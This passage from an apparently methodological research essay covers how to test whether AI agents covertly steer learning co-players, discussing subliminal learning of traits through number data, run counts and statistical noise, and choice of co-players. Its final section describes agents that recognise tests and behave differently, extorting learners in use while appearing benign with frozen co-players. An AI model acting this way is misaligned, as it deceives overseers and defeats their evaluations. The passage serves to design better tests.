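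None of these environments measures a change in weights. Approving a request is a single decision, so the first three measure action influence. The research environment records a change over a whole run, which is update influence if the history counts as learned state. But the colleague can still see the forum at the end, so a researcher could test whether anything lasted by giving it a new task without the posts. The scoring for the research environment also needs more support, because the people Smith and colleagues hired to check their automatic graders saw transcripts only from the other four environments.

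### Influence that nobody can see in the data

Studies of subliminal learning, by contrast, measure learning directly. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. A "teacher" model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them comes to prefer owls too. A later version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broad misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

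In this form of paired runs, two students start with the same weights and train on number sequences from different teachers. The researcher then questions both students with no teacher present. Any consistent difference between them must have come through the numbers. A monitor checking the numbers for signs of persuasion would find nothing, so reading an agent's messages cannot replace training a learner on them.

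It is also a clear case of influence without an incentive, since the teacher continues number sequences and gains nothing from what the student learns. It differs from the shapers described earlier both in this lack of incentive and because the student learns by imitating examples instead of by seeking reward.

A negative result can depend heavily on how the student trains. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the same 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all the weights freely, and 87% of the time when training could change them only through a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that allows very few directions of change.

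*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had attributed the effect to the use of such adapters (LoRA is the usual kind). Feng and colleagues reject this because two other ways of restraining the training, penalising large changes to the weights and adding more distinct examples, also strengthened the transfer. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who tested only one training method could wrongly conclude that an influential teacher is harmless.

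The result also depends on which questions are asked. When asked for their favourite animal in one word, many students answered "Qwen", the name of a family of language models, but they mentioned the teacher's animal when they told stories or answered everyday questions. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of response.

Most of the evidence so far is about simple preferences. Nature Asia reports that the original researchers consider the mechanism unclear and want further work on more complex traits. Transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, so a test that uses a student built on a different base model may miss it.

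### Noise, divergence and the number of runs

Two learners can end up far apart even if the same agent taught both. In a neural network, a different move early in training leads to a slightly different update, which leads to different data for the next update, and the gap can keep growing. A researcher who compared only one learner from each condition could easily mistake this divergence for the agent's influence.

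Starting both runs from the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, helps only until the learners act differently. After that, the same draws produce different events. The researcher therefore needs several runs with the agent and several with the comparison policy. Differences among runs with the same partner show how much divergence to expect by chance, and the agent's influence is the difference between the two groups beyond that amount.

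The reciprocity example shows how large the noise can be. Suppose the learner estimates its gradient from a batch of 1,000 rounds at p = 0.5. With the extortioner, the true gradient is 0.02 but the typical error is 0.045, so the learner moves towards defection in about a third of batches. A researcher would need about 98 runs with each opponent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the extortioner from the equalizer after a single batch, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. After ten batches, about ten runs with each would be enough, because the influence has grown tenfold and the noise only about threefold.

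Longer runs are therefore the most efficient way to detect slow steering of a simple learner, but they can make steering harder to detect when the learner diverges chaotically. If every run ends in either full cooperation or full defection, and the agent raises the share of cooperative endings from 40% to 60%, the researcher needs about 95 runs in each condition to detect the change, however long the runs last. Smith and colleagues were similarly limited. With 100 runs per condition in each scenario, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect for a single pair of models only if it was at least roughly 13 to 25 percentage points.

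Retraining takes the most compute of the tests because each run trains the agent in full. If all five original runs produce extortion and all five retraining runs produce defection, chance alone would give that split only once in 252 times. If four of the five original runs produce extortion and four of the five retraining runs produce defection, chance alone would give a split at least that strong about one time in ten. A few runs can therefore be enough only when the behaviour is very consistent.

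### Which co-players to test with

An agent's influence depends on its co-player as well as on the agent, so a test with one co-player is weak evidence about its influence on others. In a negotiation over meeting times, Smith and colleagues found that agents told to persuade got their preferred time in 62% of runs with GPT-5.4 mini and in 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude usually offered a compromise, and most of the negotiations with Claude ended without a deal.

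A learner's starting point can also hide an agent's influence. A learner that begins as a full defector and never tries anything else will not discover how the extortioner responds to cooperation, so it learns the same thing from the extortioner as from a constant defector. The test should include learners that start in different places and learn at different speeds, some that adapt in context, and some that resemble the co-players the agent will meet in use. Testing known shapers as positive controls can show whether a given set of learners is sensitive enough to reveal steering.

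The length of the test matters for the same reason, and a short test can miss most of the effect. In a small trial of the research environment, with one pair of models and more detailed instructions, the colleague changed direction in 20% of eight-turn runs and 64% of 16-turn runs.

### Agents that behave differently under test

An agent may notice that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues controlled for this only by giving their agents neutral job titles, and they point out that this awareness could bias the results either way. A model might behave better because it recognises a safety test, or worse because it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

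An agent can detect a steering test from the manipulation the test uses. An agent that adjusts to a frozen co-player, as Shaper did, might extort learners in use but play an ordinary best reply whenever it is tested with a frozen co-player. This change in behaviour is informative if the researcher also has runs with a learning co-player for comparison, but with only the frozen runs, the agent would appear not to steer.

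Swapped updates are harder to detect because the co-player keeps changing, but an agent that tracks its co-player closely could still detect that its replies no longer have an effect. The researcher can limit this by starting the swap at an unpredictable point and recording what the agent does in the first few batches afterwards, before it has had time to detect the swap.

In paired runs, the agent meets an ordinary learner, and only the researcher knows that a copy of that learner is training with someone else. Paired runs are therefore the hardest of the four tests for an agent to recognise. A researcher who suspects that an agent behaves differently when tested should rely on them most, and should use co-players copied from actual use where possible. Retraining can show why the agent steers, which paired runs can't. But if the training process already produces agents that recognise tests,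 the retrained agent may recognise them too, and the researcher would then be comparing only how the two agents behave when tested.
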